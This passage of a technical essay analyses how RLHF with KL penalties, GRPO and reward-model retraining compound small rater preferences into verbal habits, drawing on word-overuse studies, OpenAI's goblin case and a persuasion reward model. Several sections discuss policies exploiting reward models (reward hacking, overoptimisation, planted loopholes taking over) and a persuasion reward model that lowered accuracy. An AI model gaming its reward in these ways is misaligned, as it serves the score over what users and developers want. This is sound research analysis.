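| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds multiply by | Prevalence if the reference model is at 1% | Prevalence if the reference model is at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 11 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 14,800 | 99% | 99.9% |

Halving the weight from 0.04 to 0.02, the value InstructGPT used, raises the prevalence of a rare habit from a tenth of outputs to more than half. At 0.001, the weight in Anthropic's early assistant, the formula gives a prevalence indistinguishable from 100%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the same point about whole answers in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, where linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability and a weight of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. However, only the ratio $\Delta/\beta$ matters,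 so the same weight can be lax for one reward model and strict for another whose scores cover a narrower range.

The table also assumes that the reference model is equally likely to use the tactic on every prompt. If its 1% prevalence came from always using the tactic on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, it would stay at 1%, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. The formula also assumes that training runs to completion, and a run that stops early may move less far from the reference model.

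*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same mathematics to prove that a KL penalty leaves some probability on every action available to the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That guarantee is weak, since with $\beta$ at 0.01 only about one reply in 150 omits the tactic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this kind of training can also preserve the breadth of a model's earlier knowledge, but a policy can keep all of that knowledge and still start every answer the same way.

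Real policies may do worse than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot represent the theoretical best policy. With a small enough $\beta$, training then favors the highest-reward policy the network can represent, however far it is from the reference model, and such policies tend to concentrate on a few outputs. This prediction is qualitative and applies to tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, but preference training involves the same trade-off between reward and distance.

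The penalty weakly discourages prevalence within each prompt, where the marginal reward falls as $p$ rises and changes sign, but the penalty on one prompt does not depend on how the policy answers others. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) writes the penalty as an average over prompts of the distance between the policy and the reference model on each prompt. If a policy opens 55% of its answers to tax questions with "Okay", the penalty on those answers is the same whether or not it opens its answers to cooking questions that way. A habit on a thousand prompts incurs a thousand times the total penalty of a habit on one, but it also earns a thousand times the reward, so the best choice on each prompt stays the same.

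The penalty can also preserve a habit. If the reference model uses "Okay" in 60% of replies to every prompt, cutting this to 10% creates a KL divergence of 0.55, while going from 10% to 60% creates one of 0.75. The penalty for removing an overused phrase is almost three quarters of the penalty for introducing it. If raters are indifferent to the phrase, so that the gap is zero, the formula leaves it at 60% for every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as a bias that persists from the reference model, because outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities even when $\beta$ is lowered.

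### Moving the reference model

Developers who train for a long time often replace the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty then starts again from zero, and the odds multiply by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ once more. After $n$ rounds that each run to the end,

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{n\Delta/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, which is relatively strict, a tactic that starts at 1% rises to 2.6%, 6.4%, 15%, 32% and then 55% over five rounds. Five rounds at 0.1 give the same result as one round at 0.02, and ten give the same result as one at 0.01. The calculation assumes that the gap stays at 0.096 in every round, as it does if the reward model is frozen or if retraining reproduces the same preference.

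*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that, if every earlier round converged, the best policy in any round $i$ is the one that a KL weight of $\beta/i$ would give with the original reference model. In its experiments, lowering the weight on that schedule did better than a constant weight but worse than moving the reference model. The paper attributes the advantage of a moving reference to keeping the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Moving the reference may therefore reduce prediction errors while compounding a habit that the raters actually prefer.

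Replacing the reference model during training is common in reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing it every 400 steps and using a KL weight of 0.001. DeepSeek's stated reason was that a policy can move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and a moving reference balances freedom to explore against stability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes ProRL, a method that resets the reference because the accumulated penalty otherwise dominates the objective and training stalls. This is sensible when the policy is learning a useful skill, but resetting also removes the accumulated penalty that was the only thing limiting a verbal habit.

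In DeepSeek's run, most of the reward came from rules that checked answers. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This limits how far any habit could build up through the reward model.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, warns that refreshing the reference makes it constrain the policy less. If the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide advises keeping the original and either raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier. Refreshing also makes drift harder to see. In the fifth round of the example, the KL divergence is 0.11 from the latest reference but 1.85 from the original, so a developer who monitors only the first figure would miss most of the drift. The guide's suggested minimum weight of 0.001 would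 not stop a gap of 0.096.

Some developers drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration when training on mathematics. If the reward came from a preference-trained model instead of checkable answers, omitting the penalty would again make total reward a straight-line function of prevalence and push prevalence to 100%.

### Comparing outputs within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a now widely used algorithm that compares several outputs to the same prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. That average includes whatever the policy commonly does, but a common tactic does not necessarily lose its reward as a result.

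Suppose the group is large and the tactic is the only thing that affects the score. The average reward is $r_0 + p\Delta$. An output with the tactic has the advantage

$$(r_0 + \Delta) - (r_0 + p\Delta) = (1-p)\,\Delta$$

and an output without it has the advantage $-p\Delta$. For a gap of 0.096, the advantage of using the tactic is 0.095 when prevalence is 1%, 0.038 at 60% and 0.001 at 99%. It shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. The expression equals $\Delta - cp$ with $c$ set to $\Delta$, and that line crosses zero only at 100%.

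As the advantage of using the tactic shrinks, the disadvantage of leaving it out grows by the same amount. At a prevalence of 99%, the rare output without the tactic has an advantage of −0.095. The difference between the two advantages is 0.096 at every prevalence, so the prevalence cost is zero. In a small group, each output also counts towards its own average. Vojnovic and Yun show that this multiplies the reward term by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ outputs. With 16 outputs, 0.096 becomes 0.090 at every prevalence.

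A group in which every output has the tactic gives no information about it. If all 16 replies open with "Okay", the subtraction removes whatever the word added to each score. This happens in 85% of groups when prevalence is 99%, so prevalence hardly changes any more. The effect of a shared opening also cancels when people rank nine replies that all have it. When prevalence is 1%, 85% of groups contain no example of the tactic, which slows its early spread. Neither extreme reverses the direction of change.

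The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. If only the tactic affects the score, the standard deviation in a large group is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the advantage becomes

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\Delta}{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Because the gap has dropped out, a tactic that wins 52.4% of comparisons gets the same push as one that wins 90%. The KL penalty then protects much less than the earlier table suggests. Vojnovic and Yun find that, for a prompt with two possible answers and large groups, the better-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is at least 99%, compared with 2.6% for the same weight without the division.

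Their result does not account for GRPO's limits on the size of each update, and it assumes that the outputs differ in no other way. Real replies also differ in accuracy, length and tone. If those differences give scores a standard deviation of 1, dividing by it changes little, and a gap of 0.096 is still a weak training signal. The danger is greatest on easy prompts, where the replies are about equally good and a stock opening may be the main difference between them.

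A tactic can also become more common relative to a rival that scores just as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses among several outcomes with no KL penalty. How fast the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes depends on each outcome's advantage times its current probability. Suppose "Okay" opens 30% of replies, "Sure" opens 20%, and both get the same score, which is higher than the other half of replies get. Both have the same positive advantage, but "Okay" gains probability faster because the policy samples it more often.

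The paper also claims that outcomes collapse even when all rewards are equal. But its own equation gives no drift toward collapse in that case, because every advantage is zero and only random fluctuations can move the policy. The more modest result still matters for habits, because an early lead can determine which of two equally good phrases a policy overuses.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency within its group, so that the reward falls as an outcome becomes more common. In theory, each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. The rule is a poor fit for preference scores because their zero point is arbitrary. If replies without the tactic score 1 and those with it score 1.096, the tactic should end up in 52% of replies. Subtracting 0.99 from every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged but raises that share to 91%.

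That rule also measures frequency across replies to a single prompt. A policy that opened half its replies to every prompt with "Okay" would come close to the balance the rule aims for in the first case, even though half of all its readers would get the same opening.

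## How small preferences in single judgements became habits

The gap of 0.096 in the last section's examples comes from an experiment in which people chose the version of a scientific abstract with more of the words a language model overuses 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, wanted to find out why chatbots overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore", and whether human feedback was responsible.

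### Words that became common after training

One study compared two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. The Base version only continues text. The Instruct version was trained further, including with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on people's choices between outputs, without a separate reward model. People still make those choices one item at a time.

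Juzek and Ward took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widespread. They gave each model the first half of every abstract and had it write the rest, which produced more than two million words per model. Then they counted how often each word appeared in the human-written and model-written text.

"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of 8,342%. That percentage is unreliable because 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in everything the Base model wrote. The rise of the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9 per million is based on larger counts. A few increases are due to chance in the sample. "Radar" rose by 2,590% because several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on the subject. But of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the real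 second halves of the abstracts.

Even at its new frequency, "nuanced" would appear in only about one in every 200 abstracts of 100 words, so nobody could notice the change by reading ten abstracts.

The two versions of Llama also differ in their training on instructions, tools and safety, so the word counts alone cannot show that human preferences caused the change. The experiment tested whether people doing a rater's job favor these words.

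### Thirty pairs of abstracts

GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. Juzek and Ward removed abstracts that were much shorter or longer than 100 words. They also removed any that contained one of 21 notorious "AI words", because earlier work had found readers wary of "delve". This left 8,710 abstracts.

The researchers scored each abstract by adding up its words' percentage increases from Base to Instruct and dividing by 1,000. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one of about the same length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The high versions averaged 7.2 and the low versions 1.7.

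Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people there, from countries where English is widely used. Nine in ten were in Africa. Each recruit saw 20 of the pairs, mixed with five checks on attention and language. The researchers excluded 158 people for missing instructions hidden in the text, 18 for answering faster than they could have read, and 11 for finishing too few items. These exclusions removed almost 47% of the recruits and left 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

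Exclusions on this scale are normal in online studies, but they make the emulation less exact. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, the experiment excluded some of the people most likely to take this shortcut, and the preference could be stronger in commercial rating work than in their results.

The remaining recruits chose the high version over the low one 52.4% of the time. According to a chi-square test, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no preference. But the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although about 213 people produced them by judging the same 30 pairs. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it reports significance relative to 0% rather than 50%, which is the relevant comparison. The published figures imply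 a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55.5%, which corresponds to a reward gap between −0.03 and 0.22. The preference is plausible, but these data don't establish it.

If the preference does exist, its small size is not very reassuring, because training with a weak KL penalty can strongly compound a gap of 0.096. However, the abstracts in each pair differed by several words, and possibly in sentence structure too, so the gap for any one word is probably smaller.

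Recruits chose the high version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they guess that the word stood out and put people off. But "nuanced" is the word whose use grew most. If the raters behind Llama had shared the recruits' dislike, preference training should have made it rarer. Perhaps those raters had different tastes or worked before the word became notorious, or perhaps something other than human preferences made the word more common.

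Juzek and Ward stress that raters and users are different populations. Raters tend to be young and live in the Global South, while most complaints about words like "delve" come from the Global North, so a model that closely matches its raters' taste can still annoy its users.

This is a rival explanation to prevalence blindness, and it calls for a different remedy. Hiring raters who resemble the readers would help if readers dislike "underscore" the first time they see it. But if readers mind it only in the twentieth abstract, the new raters would approve of it as readily as the old ones did. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody varied how common the words were. It emulated rating work in a laboratory, so it bears on the first step of the argument, that a slight preference exists in single judgements. Nobody trained a model on the recruits' choices, so the claim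 that such a preference produced Llama's vocabulary remains an inference.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI had access to the rewards and outputs from its own training runs, which outside researchers lack.

The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, though the habit may have begun earlier. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to add it to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

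OpenAI does not give the starting rate, but a hypothetical one shows how easy such a change is to miss. If 1 reply in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, 2.75 in 10,000 did afterwards. Someone who read 1,000 of the later replies would have a 76% chance of finding no mention of a goblin.

The habit grew again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reported complaints that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". This time staff found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had picked "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

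The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is close to evidence of a positive reward gap, but the comparison was between different outputs rather than between the same output with and without the creature word. Goblins may have appeared mostly in answers that were livelier throughout and would have scored well without them. OpenAI also does not report the size of the advantage, explain why the reward favored creatures, or say whether the score came from a model trained on human preferences.

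### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet when OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it. For instance, if the share of Nerdy replies that mentioned goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other replies that did so might rise from 0.01% to 0.04%.

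The calculations in the last section find the best policy for each prompt separately, so they miss effects that spread between prompts. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, and an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others. Rewarding the tactic on a small part of the traffic can therefore raise its prevalence where it was never rewarded.

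Zhao, Wu and colleagues reproduced this kind of spread in two small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned the models on answers that all contained the word "Goblin", using one of 15 system prompts each time, and then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and about 50% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was largely confined to the prompt used in training. Across prompts and behaviours, habits spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal state close to its default.

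Since OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, this result alone would suggest that the goblins should have stayed mostly within that personality. But after a first round of goblin lessons with no system prompt, a second round under one persona left a difference of only 5 points between that persona and the others, compared with 64 points without the first round. Part of this drop is automatic, because the first round had already taught the word everywhere. But the first round also made an unrelated habit taught later, agreeing with users, spread more widely. Zhao and colleagues taught by example rather than with a reward, so their experiment shows that such leakage is possible, but not how much of it occurred at OpenAI.

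OpenAI describes a second way a preference can become a habit, through the reuse of model outputs as training data. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, and the policy learns to mention them more often. Developers then select outputs like these as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text, so the next model learns to mention goblins too. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

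This kind of recycling makes the habit more frequent at the start of the next round of training, and a KL penalty measured from that starting point helps to preserve it. GPT-5.5 fits this account, since it never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex for that model. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

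These are sensible repairs for a habit that has already been identified. The instruction and the filter apply equally to the first goblin and the thousandth, so they work as per-item penalties. Removing the reward takes away this tactic's advantage but would not stop another pet metaphor from spreading in the same way. People outside the training loop were the ones who responded to how often goblins appeared. They complained, counted words in ChatGPT's traffic and traced the cause over several months.

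A penalty on changes to the model's default behaviour would have reduced the leakage to other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty on answers written without a system prompt, goblin mentions in the same model fell from about 50% to 6% under other prompts but stayed at 64% under the training prompt. The model still incurred no extra penalty for repeating the habit in the persona where it had learned it.

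The goblin case is better evidence than the word experiment that a reward for single outputs can produce a habit, because it follows one tactic from a reward through training to public use. But it is OpenAI's own investigation, and the data are unpublished. A direct test would repeat the training run without the Nerdy reward but with everything else unchanged, and OpenAI reports no such run.

### Why no single answer looked wrong

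OpenAI observes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, or even charming. Under the Nerdy prompt it was arguably an improvement, since the instructions asked for playful language. A grader who gave such a reply a slightly higher score was doing the job properly. The problem was repetition across many later replies, which the grader did not see.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, count an expression as a tic only if it recurs and has little to do with what the situation calls for, so identifying one takes repeated observations. Excessive flattery, by contrast, can be visible in one sentence. Some mentions of goblins must have been bad individually, as a troll in a sober bug report would be, and a per-item penalty is enough for those.

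No one has published a breakdown of the goblins into good and bad uses, but Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this for a Chinese habit in *Not X, but When*. They studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a construction that Chinese readers, like English ones, associate with chatbots. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing. A language model proposed labels for 307 uses, and the labels were then audited. Four uses, or 1.3%, were defective, for example because they rejected something true. Another 52.8% were correct but unneeded, often because nobody had suggested X. The remaining 45.9% were useful.

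A rater who looks for errors would pass almost all of these sentences. A more careful rater could object to the unneeded ones, so Peng and colleagues treat the problem as one of judging context. Their figures suggest that removing the unneeded uses would still leave an excess. In the human sample, 63.6% of uses were useful. If the mix of uses is similar in all five models, they produce useful ones about 1.8 to 6.6 times as densely as people do. This estimate is rough, because the human sample had only 33 uses and the people were answering different prompts, but it suggests that raters would miss part of the excess if they judged each sentence separately.

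Peng and colleagues also tested reward models for the preference. They took answers that used "not X, but Y" unnecessarily and reordered the construction to "Y, not X", without changing the content. Three of five publicly available reward models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favored the reordered version. These percentages measure how often the original scored higher, not how much higher, but without a KL penalty even a tiny difference in score is enough to produce the habit.

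Language models acting as judges were no more discerning. Two of them preferred the original to a version that simply stated Y even where nothing in the context called for the correction, one clearly and the other slightly, and their preference was almost the same where the correction was useful. In open models with public intermediate versions, both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization tended to make the construction more frequent. This independently supports the pattern in the goblin case, although Wu and colleagues still regard the mechanism behind overused words as unsettled.

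### A reward model for changing minds

Goblins and stock phrases are matters of style, and nobody trained the models to persuade with them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model specifically for persuasion. They studied 19 language models and 707 political issues. Across three experiments, 42,357 different British adults took part, and the reported total of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once.

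Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could stop after two turns and had a maximum of ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. From each partial conversation, the model learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and ratings, mainly to avoid fitting the training data too closely. Its scores were therefore based on measured changes of opinion instead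 of raters' preferences.

At each turn, the talking model drafted 12 replies, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant received the one that the reward model ranked highest. The researchers kept both models' weights frozen, so they did not train the talking model against the reward model's scores.

This kind of selection can only promote tactics that already appear in the drafts. Suppose a tactic appears in 1% of drafts and the reward model always ranks it first. It would then appear in 11% of replies chosen from 12 drafts, and 18% of those chosen from 20. Training against the same scores could increase its use much more, because each update would put the tactic into more of the next drafts. All the drafts also followed one assigned strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts, so the reward model could not choose a better one. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their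 result is probably a lower bound on how much reward models could increase persuasiveness.

In two open Llama models, using the reward model to choose among drafts added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3, an increase of almost a third. In the commercial models it added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate more than 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

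The gain came with a loss of accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama conversations by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89 points. False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make up evidence lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because the score measured only opinion change. Inaccuracy is a fault in individual replies, so a fact-checker could penalize it one reply at a time.

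The study explains persuasion mainly by the number of checkable claims a model makes. Instructing the model to present facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies, and across strategies each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion, so the reward model was probably also selecting for something the study did not identify. Tactics that nobody has named could be becoming more common as a result.

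### What separate conversations leave out

How well it works to pack a conversation with claims could depend on how common the tactic is. When instructed to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This may impress a voter who encounters it once, but voters who get it from every campaign's chatbot might learn to discount it, much as employers discounted tailored cover letters once software could write them. Or the tactic might keep working even when it is common, because a relevant new fact can inform people no matter how many others they have heard.

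The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Some people took part more than once, but no condition assigned anyone to encounter the same tactic repeatedly, and none varied how many other messages used it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion at only one level of exposure, so their results are compatible with a large prevalence cost or with none.

In a follow-up one month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. This shows how long one conversation's effect lasts, but not whether a tenth conversation in the same style would work as well as the first. The researchers doubt whether people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a paid survey.

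The frozen reward model's scores would not have changed even if later audiences had grown weary of claim-heavy replies. To measure this fatigue, researchers could give one group several weeks of claim-heavy conversations and another group a mixture of tactics, then give both groups the same claim-heavy conversation. If the first group were persuaded less, the difference would show how much of its effect the tactic loses through repetition. Widespread use could also reduce trust among people who had never met the tactic themselves, but measuring that would need a larger experiment that varied how common the tactic was across whole communities.

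## What retraining a reward model corrects and what it leaves alone

The obvious remedy for a frozen reward model is to retrain it on fresh labels. This makes an overused tactic costly only if four premises hold:

1. The new reward model matches what raters currently choose.
2. Raters choose the tactic less often as it spreads.
3. The reward model's inputs allow it to represent that change.
4. Updates keep pace with the policy.

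The premise that raters turn against a tactic after seeing it many times is about human behavior and needs its own evidence. Simple arithmetic can test much of the other three premises, which concern the training system.

### Fresh labels, same preference

Suppose that raters do not react to prevalence, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed taste $u(x,y)$ in place of the reward model's score. With enough labels, a new reward model recovers $u$, up to a constant for each prompt, whichever policy produced the outputs, as long as that policy sometimes produces each kind. A habit changes how often a given pair is compared, but not how often each side wins. The gap for "Okay" therefore stays at 0.096, and the prevalence cost is zero even though the reward model is new.

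Labelling more often does not change this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under Bradley–Terry preferences, the policy that solves the ordinary RLHF problem is still a stationary point of a version of DPO that draws new pairs from the current policy at every update. Once training reaches that policy, comparisons of its new outputs do not change it on average.

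Retraining can still greatly reduce a habit by correcting a prediction error. Suppose the first reward model wrongly gives "Okay" a gap of 0.5, while the raters' real preference is worth 0.096. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a reference model that uses the word in 1% of replies, the word would appear in 60% of replies under the first reward model and 2.6% under the retrained one. The retrained model would still give the word the same score at any prevalence, though a developer might take the drop as a sign that raters had tired of it. If the first model had instead missed the raters' slight preference, an accurate replacement would introduce the habit.

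Fixing a reward model's known errors does not prevent new ones. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the exploits they had identified, the next policy mostly found different exploits. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), updating the evaluator alongside the policy keeps the evaluator's scores reliable on new kinds of output, but the two can settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

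### Four rounds with an unchanging judge

Wolf and colleagues measured how much repeated retraining corrects. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulating human feedback, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the raters. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained against the smaller model for 6,000 steps. The researchers could then compare the training score with the gold score, which they treated as the truth.

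In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The gold score and the reward model's score came closer together with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling all the labels collected so far worked best. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the mixture of old and new. Combining several reward models, by averaging their scores or their weights, also did not beat pooling.

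Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attributed this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become less varied. A verbal habit could become entrenched in the same way, because a policy that opens 99% of its replies with "Okay" rarely produces the alternative that a corrected reward model would reinforce.

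These results support the premise that a retrained model matches its labels better, but they cannot show whether a tactic does harm by becoming common. The gold model is a frozen scorer of single outputs, so it gives a pair the same label in round four as in round one, even if "Okay" has become a much more common opening in the meantime. This amounts to assuming that raters never tire of anything. "Overoptimisation" here means disagreement between the small model and the gold model. If both give slightly higher scores to replies that open with "Okay", they can agree perfectly even when the policy opens every reply that way.

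The researchers could turn this set-up into a test by subtracting a penalty from the gold score of each output that uses the tactic, and making the penalty larger as the tactic's share of the round's outputs grows. Four rounds would then show whether the small model learns this penalty.

### Too few contrasting pairs

Even if raters do turn against a tactic, their labels show it only when one output in a pair has the tactic and the other does not. If the policy writes both outputs independently and has the same prevalence $p$ on every prompt, the share of such pairs is

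$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 50% when half of the outputs contain the tactic, but 9.5% when 95% do. The table shows how this affects a developer who wants to measure how often the tactic wins. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to reduce the margin of error to 2.4 points, the size of the preference in the running example.

| Prevalence | Contrasting pairs in 1,000 | 95% margin of error | Pairs needed for a margin of 2.4 points |
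|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | ±4.4 points | 3,300 |
| 95% | 95 | ±10 points | 17,600 |
| 99% | 20 | ±22 points | 84,000 |

If raters prefer the response with the tactic 52.4% of the time, a sample of 95 contrasting pairs still has about a one-in-three chance of mostly favoring the response without it. If raters had tired of the tactic and chose it only 45% of the time, its win rate across 95 labels would typically fall between 35% and 55%, so the sample might not rule out the old 52.4%. Labels therefore provide less evidence about the tactic as its use becomes more widespread.

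The formula gives an upper limit on the share of same-prompt pairs in which only one reply uses the tactic. If a policy always uses the tactic on half of its prompts and never on the others, the tactic's overall prevalence is 50%, but no two replies to the same prompt differ in whether they use it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports this kind of saturation in a small model trained on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Once one exploit took over, it crowded out the others, so each run produced at most one or two takeovers. Of the 21 main runs on harder problems, 12 had at least one. The researchers had planted the exploits in the model's earlier training examples, so these runs show how one pattern displaces others but not how often such patterns arise without being planted.

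A developer can get more contrasts by pairing each output from the current policy with one from the reference model. If the two use the tactic 95% and 1% of the time, only one reply uses it in 94% of pairs. But the trained policy's replies are probably better in other ways too, and the new reward model may learn to score "Okay" highly because it appears alongside those improvements. Comparing each reply with a copy that lacks the word avoids this problem, but only for a tactic someone has already noticed.

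### One gap at a time

A retrained reward model still computes $r_\phi(x,y)$ from a prompt and an output. Because it has no input for prevalence, it can only learn a single gap for a given prompt and output, which stays fixed until the next retraining. Within each round, the total reward is still linear in $p$, with a new slope. The model can penalize prevalence only through changes in its weights between rounds.

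Old labels can therefore outweigh new ones when the two are pooled. Suppose that in an early round half of the replies had the tactic and raters chose it in 60% of contrasting pairs. Now 95% of replies have it and raters choose it only 40% of the time. If each round has 1,000 pairs, the early one supplies 500 contrasts and the late one 95. Raters chose the tactic in 56.8% of the pooled contrasts, which gives a gap of 0.27, while the gap that fits current opinion is −0.41. It would take six such late rounds to bring the pooled share below half.

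Pooling did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment partly because every old label remained correct. When raters' preferences shift with prevalence, some old labels become outdated, and the reward model cannot directly identify which. Other features of the text might partly distinguish them, such as length if later replies are longer, but the model would then be learning an accidental link between length and raters' preferences. Pooling still dampens swings between rounds, but it also slows the model's response to change, and saturated rounds have less influence than their share of the labels would suggest.

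### How slow updates could cause cycles

Suppose that raters do react to prevalence and that each new reward model measures the current gap exactly, using only the newest labels. Let the gap be $0.096 - 0.96p$ as before, with its turning point at 10%. Each round runs to convergence with the latest policy as its reference, so it multiplies the odds of using the tactic by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. In logarithms,

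$$\log\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} + \frac{0.096 - 0.96\,p_n}{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, prevalence rises from 1% to 2.3%, 4.8%, 7.6%, 9.4% and 9.9%, and settles at 10%. Advocates of retraining would want it to work this way.

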